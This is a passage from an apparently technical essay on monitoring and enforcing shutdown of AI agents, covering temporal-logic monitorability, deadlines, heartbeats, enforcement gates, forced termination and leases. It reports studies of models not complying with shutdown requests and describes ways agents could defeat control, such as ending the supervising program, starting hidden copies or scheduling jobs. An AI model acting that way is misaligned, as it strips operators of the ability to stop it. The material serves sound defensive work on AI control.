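2. Ignore every U whose interval has an upper limit. Also ignore every U that stands for "next", since the next event always comes. Amara and colleagues call the remaining ones unconstrained.
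3. Count how many negations each unconstrained U is under.

The formula is violation-monitorable if all the counts are odd, satisfaction-monitorable if all are even, and both if it has no unconstrained U operators.

The original shutdown requirement, G(stop → F halted), becomes

¬(true U (stop ∧ ¬(true U halted))).

The outer U is under one negation and the inner U is under two, so the rule doesn't apply. Adding a deadline to the inner U removes it from the count, leaving only the outer U, which is under one negation. The formula is therefore violation-monitorable.

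| Formula | Negations above each unconstrained U | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| F halted | 0 | satisfaction-monitorable |
| G ¬cross | 1 | violation-monitorable |
| G(stop → F halted) | 1 and 2 | none |
| G(stop → F_[0,30] halted) | 1 | violation-monitorable |
| G_[0,3600](stop → F_[0,30] halted) | no unconstrained U | both |
| G(stop → F_[0,30](paused ∧ F halted)) | 1 and 2 | none |

The fifth formula applies only to stop commands in the first hour. A monitor will either confirm or refute it within about an hour and thirty seconds. A company could use it for an acceptance test of the stop command, though a "true" verdict would not cover commands given after the first hour.

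The last formula requires the agent to pause within 30 seconds of a stop command and to halt at some later time, but the halt is what needs the deadline. A monitor can detect a missed pause, but it can't detect that an agent which paused on time will never halt. Amara and colleagues use a formula of the same form to show that including a deadline doesn't guarantee that a requirement is monitorable in their sense.

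When the rule gives no result, the formula may still be monitorable. For example, G p ∨ F ¬p has one U under an odd number of negations and one under an even number, yet every trace satisfies it, so a monitor can output "true" immediately. Amara and colleagues don't claim that their rule finds every monitorable MTL formula.

Engineers also have to be careful when they rewrite timed formulas by hand, because some familiar LTL equivalences fail. Suppose the agent must halt between 10 and 20 seconds from now and must not act before it halts. In LTL, an "until" requirement fails in one of two ways: the awaited event never comes, or something forbidden happens first. Copying the interval into both cases gives "no halt between 10 and 20 seconds" or "an act between 10 and 20 seconds, before any halt in that interval". An agent that acts at 0 seconds and halts at 10 violates the requirement, but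 neither case covers the violation, because the halt falls within the interval and the act comes before it. Amara and colleagues found this mistake in their own 2025 paper and replaced the translation that relied on it.

### Time has to keep advancing

The result for bounded response assumes that every trace runs at least until the deadline. Mathematically, a trace can contain infinitely many events within one second, at times ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on. If a stop command occurs at time 0 and no halt follows, this trace violates the 30-second requirement. But each of its prefixes ends before one second, so the agent could still halt in time after any of them, and the monitor never reaches a verdict.

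No real system can behave like this, so Amara and colleagues exclude such traces. The assumption can still fail if the clock is faulty. If the clock that supplies the timestamps freezes, the monitor will wait forever for the deadline. If someone sets the clock back by an hour, the verdict will come an hour late. The monitor should therefore measure intervals with a clock that only counts upwards, not with the time of day.

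### When one timer is not enough

How much memory a monitor needs depends on where the interval begins. For [0,30], one timer for the oldest unanswered command is enough, for the same reason as with steps.

Suppose instead that the company wants the agent to spend at least five seconds saving its work, so it requires a halt between 5 and 30 seconds after each command. The operator gives one command at 0 seconds and another at 20, and the agent halts at 22. This halt meets the requirement for the first command but comes too soon after the second, which requires a halt between 25 and 50 seconds. The monitor therefore has to record when each command arrived.

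If commands can arrive arbitrarily fast, no fixed amount of memory is enough for the monitor to handle every run. Amara and colleagues note that limiting how many events can occur in a given time solves the problem. With at most one command per second, for example, the monitor never needs to remember more than about thirty commands. An operator who has no reason to forbid an early halt can also avoid the problem by starting the interval at 0.

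### Deciding whether a timed requirement is monitorable

Research on the monitorability of timed requirements is recent. Amara and colleagues published their first results in 2025. Later that year, Thomas Møller Grosen and colleagues took a different approach, extending Pnueli and Zaks's definition of monitorability to timed traces. Amara and colleagues compare the two approaches.

The pause-then-halt requirement is monitorable under the definition Grosen and colleagues use, because the agent could always fail to pause at the next stop command. A monitor would still fail to detect a violation by an agent that pauses but never halts.

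An ideal monitor gives each verdict at the earliest possible moment. Grosen and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can compute these verdicts for every MTL formula. An ideal monitor must output "true" before the first event whenever every trace satisfies the formula, and no algorithm can determine in general whether every trace satisfies an MTL formula. The same limit applies to requirements written as nondeterministic timed automata, which are finite-state machines that have clocks and may have several possible next states.

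Monitorability can be decided when the requirement is a deterministic timed automaton, in which the event and the clock readings always determine the next state. The shutdown deadline can be written as such an automaton, with one clock timing the oldest unanswered command.

Amara and colleagues avoid the limit by not requiring the earliest possible verdict. Their monitors never give a wrong verdict, and they report every violation of a violation-monitorable formula after finitely many events, but a verdict may come later than necessary. Dropping the requirement matters little for a shutdown deadline, since a simple timer reports a missed deadline as soon as it passes.

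### Acting on silence

A monitor that runs only when it receives an event can miss the most obvious failure, an agent that freezes after the operator gives a stop command. The log then receives no more entries, so a monitor that counts steps stays at the same number forever. A monitor that compares timestamps also misses the failure, because it never receives a timestamp after the deadline.

Amara and colleagues' monitors therefore take delays as input as well as events. In practice, the monitor needs its own clock and has to run outside the agent's process so that it keeps running if the agent freezes. When a stop command arrives, the monitor sets a 30-second timer, which it cancels if the agent halts. If the timer runs out first, the monitor reports a violation, even if it has received no other events.

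A missing halt message shows that an agent missed its deadline only if a message sent on time would already have arrived. Suppose the deadline is 30 seconds. If the agent halts after 29 seconds and the message takes two seconds to arrive, a monitor that reports a violation at 30 seconds will be wrong. If delivery takes at most five seconds, the monitor can avoid this error by waiting 35 seconds and then checking the timestamp of any halt message it has received. If messages can take any amount of time or get lost, a missing message doesn't prove that the agent was late.

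Intervals are also hard to measure across machines, because their clocks never agree exactly. Suppose the operator's computer logs the stop command at 10:00:00.0 and the agent's machine logs the halt at 10:00:29.8. If the clocks run at the same speed but may differ by up to half a second, the true interval could be anywhere from 29.3 to 30.3 seconds. Nobody can tell from the log whether the agent met a 30-second deadline, and later events won't change that.

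*Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for systems whose clocks stay within a known distance of each other. Its monitor outputs "true" if every timing compatible with the logs satisfies the requirement, "false" if every such timing violates it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Checking all possible timings exactly can take a great deal of computation, so the paper introduces an approximate method that was up to a million times faster in many of its experiments. This method's "true" and "false" verdicts are still correct, but it is inconclusive more often. The paper also combines it with the exact method for cases where that matters.

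For a single stop command, an operator can avoid most of this by choosing a deadline with some slack. If the agent normally halts within two seconds, half a second of clock error will rarely change whether it is judged to have met a 30-second deadline.

### Heartbeats with a deadline

The same rewriting works for GF heartbeat. With a limit in steps, it becomes

G F≤k heartbeat.

Any k + 1 consecutive positions must now include at least one heartbeat. This is bounded response with "true" in place of "stop", so every position counts as a request for a heartbeat. The earlier counter still works and reports a violation after k + 1 consecutive positions without a heartbeat. The new requirement is a safety property and implies GF heartbeat, but a monitor can't confirm it, because the heartbeats could always end later.

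When the deadline is in seconds, the obvious formula, G F_[0,10] heartbeat, does not guarantee a heartbeat at least every ten seconds in the version of MTL that Amara and colleagues use, which evaluates formulas only at recorded events. If a log contains only heartbeats an hour apart, every event satisfies F_[0,10] heartbeat because it is itself a heartbeat. The whole formula is then true, even though the agent is silent for almost an hour at a time.

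A better version requires each heartbeat to be followed by another one:

F_[0,10] heartbeat ∧ G(heartbeat → F_(0,10] heartbeat)

The round bracket excludes 0, so a heartbeat can't count as its own successor. The first part makes sure that the heartbeats begin. The monitor needs one timer, which it restarts at every heartbeat.

This requirement would also raise an alarm after every successful shutdown, because a halted agent sends no heartbeats. To avoid that, the operator can accept a halt in place of the next heartbeat:

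F_[0,10](heartbeat ∨ halted) ∧ G(heartbeat → F_(0,10](heartbeat ∨ halted))

If the agent freezes, the monitor reports a violation ten seconds after the last heartbeat. It reports no violation if the agent shuts down properly and the log records the halt in time.

The heartbeat deadline complements the shutdown deadline because it can reveal a frozen agent before anyone tries to stop it. But a missed heartbeat doesn't show that the agent has stopped working. The part of the program that sends heartbeats may have crashed while the rest continues to send emails, or the network between the agent and the monitor may have failed. The monitor can only report the missed heartbeat, whereas a lease would also end the agent's permission to run.

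## What is lost when a deadline stands in for "eventually"

A deadline lets the monitor report a violation, but it changes which runs count as obedient. An agent that halts 31 seconds after a stop command meets the original requirement to halt eventually but fails a 30-second one. How much this matters depends on whether the operator wanted to allow slower runs and on how the operator chooses the deadline.

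### Obedient runs that meet no deadline

Suppose the company restarts the invoice agent after every halt, and the agent takes one step longer to halt each time. With a dash for a position where none of the four events occurs, the trace begins:

stop, halted, stop, –, halted, stop, –, –, halted, …

If an agent first halts n positions after the nth stop command, it obeys every command, and the trace satisfies G(stop → F halted). But the trace violates G(stop → F≤k halted) for every deadline k, because the halt for command k + 1 comes k + 1 positions later, which is one position too late.

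If halts are permanent, every obedient run meets some deadline. Take any trace that satisfies G(stop → F halted) under that assumption.

1. If it contains no stop command, it meets every deadline.
2. Otherwise, let m be the position of the first command and h the first position from m onwards at which the agent is halted. The requirement guarantees that h exists.
3. A command at a position i between m and h waits h − i steps, which is at most h − m.
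4. A command after h finds the agent already halted and waits no time at all.

The trace therefore meets the deadline k = h − m. But k depends on the trace, and no single deadline covers all obedient runs. For any k, a run can have a stop command at position 1 and a permanent halt starting at position k + 2. The agent in that run obeys, but misses the deadline by one step.

### False alarms and slow alarms

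Suppose the agent always halts after a stop command, but the time it takes follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 4 seconds. The chance that a halt takes longer than d seconds is then e^(−d/4). The original requirement was only that the agent eventually halt, so every alarm for a missed deadline is false. A longer deadline produces fewer false alarms, but if the agent ignores a command, the monitor can't report it until the deadline has passed.

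| Deadline | Sound stops wrongly flagged | Delay before the monitor reports an ignored command | Share of alarms that are real, if the agent ignores 1 command in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 8.2% | 10 s | 1.2% |
| 20 s | 0.67% | 20 s | 13% |
| 30 s | 0.055% | 30 s | 64% |

The last column depends on how rare real failures are. Out of 1,000 commands, the agent obeys 999 and ignores one. A 10-second deadline flags the ignored command and about 82 of the obeyed ones, so only about one alarm in 83 is real.

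In this example, extending the deadline works well, because every extra 9.2 seconds cuts the false alarms to a tenth. With real stopping times, waiting longer may help less. Suppose 95% of halts take 2 seconds on average, and the other 5%, which occur while the agent is running a slow database query, take 42 seconds on average (both exponentially distributed). The overall mean is still 4 seconds, but a 30-second deadline now flags 2.4% of sound stops, about 44 times as many as before. Getting back to 0.055% would take a deadline of more than three minutes. The company therefore needs to know how long its slowest halts take, but these are the rarest in its logs.

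### What the agent can do before the deadline

Suppose the agent makes 50 tool calls a second and must halt within 10 seconds of an operator's stop command. If it carries on at full speed for 9 seconds and then halts, it meets the deadline but makes 450 calls after the command.

A shorter deadline is a poor remedy. Five seconds would still allow up to 250 calls, and with the exponential stopping times above it would flag 29% of sound stops. It is better to add a separate rule about acting:

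G(stop → F_[0,10] halted) ∧ G(stop → G ¬act)

If every tool call counts as an act, the first forbidden one comes about 0.02 seconds after the command, and the monitor reports it then. The extra rule also allows a longer deadline, because an agent that has no outside effects while it shuts down can take 30 or 60 seconds at little risk. The longer deadline means fewer false alarms for the operator.

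The rule is too strict if the command takes time to arrive. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, about ten calls go out before the agent could know to stop, so even an obedient agent fails. The operator can allow one second of grace by replacing the second half with G(stop → G_[1,10] ¬act), which forbids acts between 1 and 10 seconds after the command. That permits about 50 calls instead of 450. Both versions are violation-monitorable by the negation-counting rule of Amara and colleagues. Some calls may be part of stopping safely, such as one that cancels a half-finished payment. The company can exempt these from "act", but it should list them in advance.

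### Where the number comes from

An engineer needs to know something about the agent to choose a deadline k, but not to write "eventually". Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, in *From Liveness to Promptness*, point out that the right k may depend on a system that doesn't exist yet, and may change whenever the system does. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2009), in *Stochastic Games with Finitary Objectives*, note that designers usually don't know which response time is achievable.

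Suppose the company measures how long the invoice agent takes to halt and sets the deadline at 30 seconds. Later it adds a tool that takes 45 seconds to compile a yearly report, and the agent can't interrupt it. A stop command sent early in a report now produces a false alarm. The deadline can also become too long. If a new model makes 200 calls a second instead of 50, it can make four times as many calls before the deadline. The formula doesn't show when its number is out of date, so the company has to measure again after each change.

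Researchers who test whether AI models obey shutdown requests must also decide how long to wait before scoring a model as not having stopped. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted such requests into recordings of agents at work. On two sets of benchmark tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, a model got one response, plus a second if it used the first to check that the request was genuine. On SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions, the limits were looser: a threshold of three turns, a 300-second limit that the software checked only when an event arrived, and an outer timeout of 900 seconds. A frozen session produces no events, so the outer timeout has to catch it.

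The researchers ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models failed to comply in 3.6% of tests on Terminal-Bench 2, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate of any model on a single dataset, at 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.

The rates on the two benchmarks measure how often models missed a deadline of one or two responses. A model that asked for a delay counted as non-compliant, even if it would have stopped one response later and so satisfied "eventually". Conversely, a model that chose to terminate counted as having stopped, although Biyani and colleagues note that this output doesn't establish that the process stays shut down.

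### When "eventually" implies a bound

An engineer who has proved that a system always halts eventually might hope that some deadline, even an unknown one, comes with the proof. For a system with finitely many states, it does. Kupferman and colleagues recount the argument for an older logic, and it carries over to the shutdown requirement:

1. Suppose the system has n states and every possible run satisfies G(stop → F halted).
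2. Suppose that in one run, the agent is still not halted n steps after a stop command. The stretch from the command onwards contains n + 1 positions, so some state occurs in it twice.
3. The system could then go round the loop between the two occurrences forever. In that run the command never gets a halt, which contradicts the first step.
4. So the agent always halts within n steps.

The bound exists, but it may be useless. A program with one kilobyte of memory can have 2^8192 states.

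The argument also requires that we can tell from a single state whether the awaited event has happened. We can do this for halting, but not for permanent isolation, FG ¬cross, which depends on the whole future. Kupferman and colleagues give a three-state example that can be read as an agent that starts inside its boundary and may stay there indefinitely. It may also cross once, then return and stay inside forever. Every run ends in permanent isolation, but the crossing can come after any number of steps, so no deadline k covers all runs.

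Kupferman and colleagues added a "prompt eventually" operator to LTL so that engineers could ask for a common bound. A system satisfies a formula with this operator if a single bound of k steps works for all its runs. They note that promptness adds nothing for a single awaited event in a single run, because an event that happens must happen after some number of steps. Promptness therefore concerns the whole set of runs, much like a hyperproperty, and a monitor watching one run can't establish it.

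A tool with a finite-state model of the system can check whether one bound k limits the wait for awaited events in every run. It divides each run into blocks of two alternating colours, then looks for a run in which some awaited event fails to arrive within two blocks, although every block contains a repeated state. The system could repeat the loops between those states any number of times, stretching the wait beyond any k. If the tool finds no such run, a common bound exists, so it doesn't need to search for k itself. This check is PSPACE-complete, the same as for ordinary LTL.

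The loop argument also assumes that the system could go round the loop forever. Designers often rule this out with a fairness assumption, which states that every process eventually gets its turn. Suppose the invoice agent halts only when a small clean-up process runs. Fairness guarantees that the process will run, but not how soon. In *Finitary Fairness*, Alur and Henzinger give the example of two processes, l and r, that run in the order l r l l r l l l r and so on. Both run infinitely often, so the schedule is fair, but r waits longer each time, like the agent that takes one step longer to halt after each successive command.

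Alur and Henzinger show that a scheduler with finite memory can't let waits grow without limit and still guarantee that every process eventually runs. If a scheduler with k states runs one of two processes more than k times in a row, it repeats a state and could then run that process forever. Alur and Henzinger therefore propose a stronger assumption, finitary fairness, which requires every run to have some bound on how long a process waits, though the bound may be unknown. For processes on separate machines, this means assuming that their speeds stay within fixed but unknown limits. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) also finds that promptness can't in general be guaranteed if scheduling can delay a process without limit.

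The operator still has to choose k, because a monitor cannot check whether every wait stays within "some unknown bound". Alur and Henzinger prove that, for schedules, this is still a liveness property and not a safety property. The same is true of shutdown, because after any prefix the agent could stay halted forever, which keeps every wait within some bound, or ignore one more command forever.

Randomness can remove the bound. According to Alur and Henzinger, a scheduler that picks l or r with equal probability at every step is fair with probability 1 and bounded with probability 0. An LLM agent may behave similarly, since it usually chooses its next step partly at random. If it always has the same small chance of taking another step before it halts, it will almost certainly halt eventually after every stop command, but over an endless series of commands it will almost certainly miss any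 fixed deadline at least once. With the exponential stopping times in the earlier example, a 30-second deadline would fail about once in 1,800 stops, and any longer deadline would still fail sometimes.

### Is the original requirement worth keeping?

Many engineers would say that little is lost, because nobody wants a shutdown that could take arbitrarily long. Kupferman and colleagues report that designers tend to read "eventually" as "within k steps, for some k I don't know yet", and that a system that meets a liveness requirement is often unacceptable unless its waiting time is bounded. If so, a deadline states what designers meant by "eventually".

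This defence is right for monitoring. No monitor can report a violation of the unbounded requirement, so the operator loses no verdict by giving it up. Most of the runs that a sensible deadline forbids but "eventually" allows are ones the operator would call failures.

However, the defence shows only that the operator wants some deadline, not that it should be 30 seconds. A halt after 31 seconds and no halt at all both produce the verdict "false", although the operator might wait a moment longer in the first case and should cut the power in the second. When the deadline passes, the operator can't tell from the verdict which case it is. Setting two deadlines helps. With the exponential stopping times, the company could issue a warning at 10 seconds and raise the alarm at 60, when only about 3 in 10 million sound stops would still be in progress.

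"Eventually" also remains useful before deployment. A proof that the stop mechanism always leads to a halt, regardless of machine speed, still holds after the company moves the agent to slower hardware, but a proof that the agent halts within 30 seconds may not. The company can use the unbounded requirement in the proof and a deadline in the monitor.

### Reporting the longest wait

A monitor can also report how long the agent takes and leave the judgement to the operator. Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, study properties whose value is a number instead of true or false. One is the maximum response time, the smallest k such that every request gets its response within k clock ticks.

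For shutdown, the monitor records the longest wait so far for the agent to obey a command. If the agent takes 3, 9 and 4 seconds to obey three commands, the recorded wait rises from 3 to 9 seconds with the second command and stays at 9 after the third. If a fourth command has been pending for 12 seconds, the recorded wait is already 12 seconds and still rising.

This figure covers every deadline, since the agent has missed a k-second deadline exactly when the figure is above k. If the company changes its deadline from 10 seconds to 20, it can keep the same monitor and check old runs against the new deadline. As with a fixed deadline, the monitor can refute "the agent never takes more than 10 seconds" but never confirm it.

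Gorostiaga and Sánchez describe a further limit in *Monitorability of Expressive Verdicts*. On a run with the values 1, 2, 3 and so on, a monitor looking for the largest value can rule out every finite answer, one after another. It can never conclude that there is no largest value, because the values might stop rising. Likewise, for the agent that takes one step longer each time, the monitor would rule out each deadline in turn but never establish that the agent meets none.

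Boker and colleagues show that no finite observation can rule out any value of the long-run average wait, high or low. An agent that averages 4 seconds over a thousand commands could average an hour over all the commands that follow, so its average so far can't show whether it meets a guarantee about the whole run.

### Reporting a suspicion

The four-verdict scheme of Bauer and colleagues needs no deadline. Its verdict on the shutdown requirement is "presumably false" whenever a command is pending, whether the operator gave it a second ago or yesterday. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) criticises the scheme as ad hoc because the verdict on a requirement such as GF heartbeat depends only on the last observation.

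Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces*, use the agent's past behaviour instead. Their example concerns requests and grants, but it works equally well with stop commands and halts. Both of these traces have seven positions:

| | Stop commands | Halts | Verdict of Bauer and colleagues | Verdict of Bartocci and colleagues |
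|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 1, 4 | 3 | presumably false | presumably false |
| Trace B | 1, 4, 7 | 3, 6 | presumably false | presumably true |

Both traces end with a command pending. In trace A, the agent obeyed the first command in two steps but has left the second unanswered for three. In trace B, the agent has obeyed every earlier command in two steps, and the last command has only just arrived. Bartocci and colleagues' method counts the steps the agent took to obey each past command and compares the longest of these waits with the pending one, in effect estimating k from the run.

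This suits an operator who has no idea what k should be, but unlike a fixed deadline, it loosens the standard for an agent that has behaved badly. After one halt that took two and a half hours, the monitor would treat any wait up to that length as normal. If an agent slowed down a little with each command, it would raise suspicion briefly each time, and then the monitor would accept the longer wait as normal.

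*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) gives a true or false verdict after any finite trace, with a number expressing confidence in it. It assumes that the system is a finite-state Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The monitor doesn't need to be given those probabilities. It builds the chain that best fits the observed steps, checks whether that chain satisfies the requirement with probability 1 or 0, and outputs "true" or "false" accordingly. Unlike the definite verdicts of LTL3, this verdict can change as more events arrive.

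An LLM agent fits the assumption badly. Its next action can depend on its whole working record, which grows with every step and seldom repeats exactly. If the monitor treats each record as a separate state, it will rarely encounter the same state twice and will have little data for its estimates. If it groups many records into one state, such as "running with a command pending", the probabilities may no longer depend on that state alone.

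## Blocking, forced termination and permission that expires

Every technique so far only reports a violation or a strong suspicion of one, and a person or another program still has to do something about the agent. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) distinguishes three jobs for a program that watches a running system. In runtime verification, the program only reports what it finds. In runtime adaptation, it reacts after a violation, for example to make a repeat less likely. In runtime enforcement, it stands between the system and the outside world and prevents the violation by suppressing the system's actions or carrying out actions of its own.

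An enforcer can work only with the events it controls. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), which concerns data protection rules, calls an event suppressable if the enforcer can prevent it and causable if the enforcer can make it happen. Which events are suppressable or causable depends on the interface the system gives the enforcer. For the invoice agent, the division might look like this.

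| Event | Can the enforcer prevent it? | Can the enforcer cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| stop | no, because the operator gives the command | no |
| act | yes, if every act passes through the enforcer | only acts that it has the access rights for |
| cross | yes, if every outgoing connection passes through it | not needed |
| halted | not needed | yes, if it can end the process |
| a second passes | no | no |

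### Enforcement by halting the target

The simplest enforcer has a single remedy. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that watch each step a program is about to take and terminate the program if the step would break the rules. Firewalls and most access checks in operating systems belong to this class. Schneider proved that such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties:

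1. The mechanism sees one run, so it can only enforce requirements that judge each run by itself. This already excludes non-interference.
2. It can't rely on what the program will do next. If a prefix breaks the requirement and only a later event would repair it, the program might end before that event, so the mechanism has to reject the prefix at once.
3. It must reject every violating run after finitely many steps.

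A requirement that meets all three conditions is a safety property. To enforce G(stop → G ¬act), the mechanism needs two states, "no stop command yet" and "stopped". One of Schneider's examples, a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file, has the same structure. On the invoice trace, the mechanism would terminate the agent at position 7, when it is about to send the second reminder.

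Ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property, so an enforcer may block more runs than necessary. However, an enforcer that blocks every run is useless, even though it is secure.

A mechanism of this kind can't enforce every safety property, so the converse of the theorem is false. Schneider's example is a rule that limits how many seconds anyone has to wait for a resource. A violation shows in a finite prefix, but the passing of time completes it, and terminating the program doesn't stop time. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, the mechanism can enforce it by halting the program before the last permitted step.

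Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this observation into an exact condition by dividing events into those the enforcer can prevent and those it can only observe. The enforcer must always be able to prevent the event that completes a violation. In their examples, "No login for three time units after a failure" is enforceable because the enforcer can watch the clock and refuse logins. "Every request gets its delivery within three time units" is not enforceable, because the violation is completed by a clock tick, which the enforcer can't prevent. For requirements that a finite-state machine can express, deciding enforceability in this sense is PSPACE-complete.

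### Withholding and inserting actions

Terminating an agent because of one forbidden email is crude. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, analysed a more flexible enforcer called an **edit automaton**, which can withhold an action, release it later, or insert an action that the program never attempted. They judge an enforcer by whether it is **sound**, letting only compliant runs reach the outside world, and **transparent**, leaving runs that already comply unchanged or at least equivalent. Transparency is needed because an enforcer that blocks everything would otherwise pass.

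Suppose every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The agent makes a payment, looks up a record and then issues the confirmation. An edit automaton withholds the payment and the look-up but reports to the agent that both went through. When the confirmation arrives, it releases all three in order. If the confirmation never arrives, the automaton never releases the payment, so no violation occurs outside the system. This requirement isn't a safety property, and an enforcer that can only halt its target can't enforce it.

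The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call **renewal properties**. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do, with each prefix judged as if it were a complete run. The automaton waits for the next compliant prefix and then releases everything it has withheld. All safety properties and some liveness properties are renewal properties.

Other properties cannot be enforced this way. If each payment needs its own numbered confirmation, an agent might always start a new payment before confirming the last one. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but after the first payment at least one is always unconfirmed, so the automaton could never release anything. Termination is unenforceable for the opposite reason. Each prefix of an endless run, taken as a complete run, has terminated, so the automaton would accept every prefix and keep releasing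 actions forever.

Withholding an action also requires that the agent can continue without its real effect. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email to which the program needs a reply. The automaton can't pretend to send the email and wait for the reply before deciding whether to really send it, because no reply will come. Many of an AI agent's tool calls likewise return results that the agent needs before it can continue.

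### A gate in front of irreversible actions

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) examines the enforcer that most agent developers build, a **gate** that receives each tool call before it takes effect. The gate takes as input the effects so far, the proposed action and the answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions about them, then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another. An allowed action cannot be undone, and a blocked one has no outside effect.

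Ray's strict notion of transparency requires that if the agent's proposed actions comply with the policy, the effects match them at every step, so the gate may not delay any of them. The gate's memory consists of a finite number of states, registers that can store data such as an email address, and counters for quantities such as the amount paid to each recipient that day.

By the theorem, such a gate can enforce a policy soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property satisfied by at least one trace, and the gate has enough memory to recognise which prefixes are not yet bad.

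The two conditions are sufficient because the gate can then track the prefix and refuse exactly those actions that would make it bad. No bad prefix gets through, and a compliant agent never proposes such an action. The proof that only safety properties can be enforced is as follows.

1. Suppose a gate enforces a policy that isn't a safety property. Some violating trace x then has no bad prefix.
2. For every t, some compliant trace therefore begins with the same t actions as x.
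3. On that compliant trace, the gate must allow action t, because it is transparent.
4. Its output depends only on the earlier effects and the proposed action. These are the same in x, so it allows action t of x too.
5. This is true for every t. The gate allows all of x, which violates the policy, so it isn't sound.

Neither random choices nor the option of substituting actions helps the gate. The second condition follows from the gate itself, because when the gate is run on any finite sequence of actions, its first refusal marks the point where the sequence becomes bad.

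The payment rule shows what an edit automaton can do that the gate can't. When the agent proposes a payment, a confirmation may or may not follow. If the gate blocks the payment, it may stop one that would have been confirmed. If it allows the payment and no confirmation comes, the money is already gone. An edit automaton could in theory hold the payment back until it was confirmed, but in practice the recipient may not confirm a payment until it arrives.

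A gate can enforce "After the user revokes access, send nothing further", one of Ray's running examples. The rule has the form G(stop → G ¬act), with the revocation as the stop command and a sent message as the act. Any message after the revocation produces a bad prefix, and one bit of memory is enough to detect this. The revocation itself never makes a prefix bad, so the gate never has to refuse it. On the invoice trace, the gate would block the second reminder at position 7 and allow the rest of the run.

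Like spending caps and quotas, the rule also belongs to a class of policies for which an engineer can check in advance whether a rule set could ever block anything. That check is in PSPACE. If the policy language allows two counters that can go down as well as up, no algorithm can perform the check for every policy, so a company might deploy a rule that never takes effect and have no tool that can detect the problem.

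The theorem assumes correct answers to the yes-or-no questions, but a fallible classifier can get them wrong. It also doesn't cover how the agent reacts to a refusal. Ray tested that reaction by running the same 389 tasks with and without a gate, in an environment where hidden instructions try to hijack the agent. With the stricter of two gates, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, and five succeeded only with it. Blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, so recordings of ungated runs can't show how well a gate will work.

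Nor does the gate end anything. An agent that ignores the revocation can keep proposing emails forever, and the gate will keep refusing them.

### Forced termination

Ray's theorem implies that no gate can enforce G(stop → F halted), because it isn't a safety property. An operator can still make the agent halt by cutting the power. Shutdown differs from most liveness requirements because the enforcer can produce the awaited event. It can end a process without the process's cooperation, but it can't supply a recipient's confirmation or the correct answer to a request. *Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security* describes an enforcer with a similar power over controllers that an attacker may have corrupted. When a controller fails to issue a required action correctly, the enforcer issues the action itself.

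The theorem still stands, because forced termination isn't transparent. A transparent enforcer leaves every obedient run alone. After a stop command, it would have to keep waiting, possibly forever, because the agent might always be about to halt by itself. Any enforcer that guarantees a halt must therefore cut short some agents that were going to obey. Few operators will object to that after a stop command. The agent loses some time for tidying up, whereas a transparent payment gate would have to start refusing legitimate payments to get the same guarantee.

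An enforcer can't stop time from passing, but it can enforce a deadline in seconds by ending the process before the deadline arrives. If the invoice agent must halt within 30 seconds of a command, the enforcer can terminate it after 25. With the exponential stopping times used earlier, which have a mean of 4 seconds, the enforcer would terminate an agent that was already obeying the command about once in 500 stops. If the enforcer instead waits until the 30 seconds are over, the agent will have missed the deadline, though the enforcer still ensures that it eventually halts.

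The guarantee holds only if the enforcer controls a mechanism that can end the process, and that mechanism works and reaches every copy of the agent.

Control can fail because the operator has no means of stopping the agent. Summer Yue was entitled to stop hers but couldn't do so from her phone. Control can also fail because the agent interferes. Schneider requires that the enforcer see every relevant step and that the target be unable to alter the enforcer's state or rules. An agent with permission to run any command on its computer may be able to end the supervising program before the program stops it. The supervisor should therefore run on a separate machine, or at least under an account that the agent can't access.

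The mechanism has to be tested, because it can fail. In the OpenAI incident of September 2026, the training run should have stopped automatically and didn't. Even the operating system's strongest command for ending a process can be slow to take effect, for example on Linux when the process is waiting for a faulty disk. Companies can test the mechanism with drills, but it takes many drills to rule out rare failures. If 50 independent drills all succeed, a company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 6%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 drills without a failure, and all of them would have to resemble a real emergency.

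The premise about copies is the hardest to test. The agent may have started a second process or scheduled a job for the next morning. The company's own software may treat a shutdown as a crash and restart the program. Cutting the power to one server doesn't stop a copy on another. An inventory of running processes can confirm that the known copies have halted, but it can't prove that there are no others. A stop command is weakest here because the operator has to send it to each copy.

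Termination can also do damage. If the invoice agent has debited one account and not yet credited another, ending it leaves the books wrong. For physical systems, which may be dangerous to switch off, *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) uses a simple backup controller that can keep the system safe starting from certain states. The main controller may take a step only if it can first show a sequence of further steps that leads back to one of those states. If it can't, the system follows the last sequence that passed the check, and the backup takes over permanently. A company could apply the same idea by refusing the first half of a transfer until the agent has filed the call that would cancel it. The supervisor could then make that call after ending the agent.

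Abate and colleagues limit their method to safety properties. They consider guaranteeing a liveness property at runtime essentially as hard as constructing a correct controller from the specification. Shutdown avoids this difficulty only because its controller is so simple.

### Permission that expires

A stop command that gets lost has no effect. With a **lease**, the operator doesn't need to get a message through, because the agent may run only while it holds a permission that expires unless someone renews it. Let "valid" mean that the lease is current. The rule is

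G(¬halted → valid),

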